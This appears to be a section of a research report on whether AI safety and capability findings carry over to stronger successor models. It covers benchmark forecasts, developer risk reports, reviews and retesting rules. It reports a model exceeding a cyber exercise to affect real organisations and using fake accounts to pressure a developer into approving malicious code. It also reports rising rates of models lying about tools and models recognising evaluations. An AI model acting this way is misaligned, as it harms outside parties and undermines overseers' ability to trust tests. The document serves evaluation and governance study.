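Forecasts are more accurate when scores are in the middle of the range. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025) used results from earlier models to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best published score then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too low, but it was about six percentage points too high, which was still close enough to be useful for planning.

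Predicting a model's score is not enough to predict whether its work will be useful. An entry in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed this benchmark's automatic tests. Scores at the top of the range also stop distinguishing one model from the next. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

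### Dispositions

Nobody has found a scaling law for honesty or restraint comparable to the one for loss. A developer can train against a particular behaviour, or accidentally encourage it, between one model and the next. The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for example, while help with violent wrongdoing became less common.

Developers can expect some continuity between models because they reuse training methods. If several generations trained in much the same way have shown no sign of a hidden, general hostility to human control, the next is less likely to have it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The argument from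 experience is weaker still if the earlier models hid the same problem from the same tests.

A trend in behaviour can reverse quickly, as it did with Mythos 5. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK's AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

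XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. A forecast extrapolated from Mythos 5 and its predecessors would therefore have been too pessimistic. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it comes from awareness, it may not carry over to real use.

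Two tests of the same disposition can also show opposite trends. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest safety gap between a team and a single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news recommender.

A trend across smaller models can reverse in larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, a model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Wei and colleagues then tested models trained with five times as much computing. Performance still declined steadily on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell with size at first and then rose, so a forecaster with only the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further decline.

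Limited ability can hide a bad disposition. If a model never finds a flaw in a security system, its behaviour gives no evidence of whether it would exploit one. Suppose an old model finds a flaw in 1% of runs and exploits it half the time, so it misbehaves in 0.5% of runs. Its successor finds a flaw in 60% of runs and exploits it 10% of the time, so it misbehaves in 6%. The new model is a fifth as likely to exploit a flaw it finds, yet it misbehaves 12 times as often. Evaluators can avoid this problem by showing the old model the flaw and recording what it does, although this may look more like a test to the model.

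### Why a finding of low risk expires

Anthropic's successive risk reports show how developers use inferences from one model to a stronger one when they decide whether a model is safe enough. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that models deployed by summer 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this finding also applied to future models within a specified scope.

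A February 2026 finding on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so it extrapolated from a stronger model to weaker ones, which is the safer direction. If the danger requires great ability, evidence that one model can't do the work is also evidence that weaker models can't. The same wouldn't be true of a disposition such as honesty, since a weaker model may be less honest.

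METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence from after the release, which in effect made up for the weak forecast. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

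By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, adds that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that misalignment risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal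 version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication.

A finding that rests on limited capability loses its support as capability grows. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, treat the chance of catastrophe as a product:

risk = P(harmful disposition) × P(able to act on it) × P(safeguards fail)

If a model has a 10% chance of having the disposition, a 0.1% chance of being able to act on it, and a 50% chance of getting past its safeguards, the risk is 0.005%. If its successor has a 20% chance of being able to act on the disposition and nothing else changes, the risk is 1%, or 200 times as high. The old result gave evaluators no reason to expect this increase, because the successor is no worse in disposition and its safeguards are no weaker. If the risk had been low because the model was unlikely to have the disposition, there would be more reason to expect it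 to stay low through another generation of similar training.

Developers could estimate when such a finding will run out, as the plutonium reviewers estimated when a pit's margin would. Suppose a danger requires an agent that can complete tasks R times as long as today's model can, and time horizons double every d months. The finding then lasts

T = d × log₂(R)

If R is 8 and horizons double every 3.6 months, T is 10.8 months, so even an eightfold margin would last less than a year at the current pace. If today's horizon is 2.3 times as long as measured, T falls to about six and a half months. This calculation crudely reduces danger to a single number, and a break in the trend could bring the date forward.

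METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Extrapolating to a stronger model to justify caution, as Anthropic did here, needs much less evidence than extrapolating to justify reassurance, because if the forecast is wrong, the company has taken some precautions too early.

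### What should trigger a new test

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains some of the most detailed retesting rules. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, based for example on time, computing used in training, stage of development or access to new tools. They must also state the conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update their report on the model if something seriously undermines that case, such as further training, additional tools or more computing at the time of use. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

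The Code also lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the developer must know of no difference in design, propensities or safeguards that would raise the risk. A substantially stronger model can't meet these conditions, so the Code doesn't let a developer apply an old result to it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

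Pachocki would add loss to the list of triggers. Under his proposal, as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining. Such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

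A trigger based on loss alone would have missed the step from GPT-4o to o3, while one based on capability indices would have missed the break in loss in 2026. Using both would catch both, but a developer can change a model's dispositions without changing either measure much. METR's criteria for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max help here because they include changes in training incentives, such as a new reward, that could alter behaviour before any score shows it.

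Rerunning the old tests may not be enough. The capability tests may be too easy for the successor, and METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. A developer can measure how much less informative the old tests have become by giving both models the old set and a new one. If the successor does better than its predecessor only on the old set, the improvement may only reflect familiarity with those tests.
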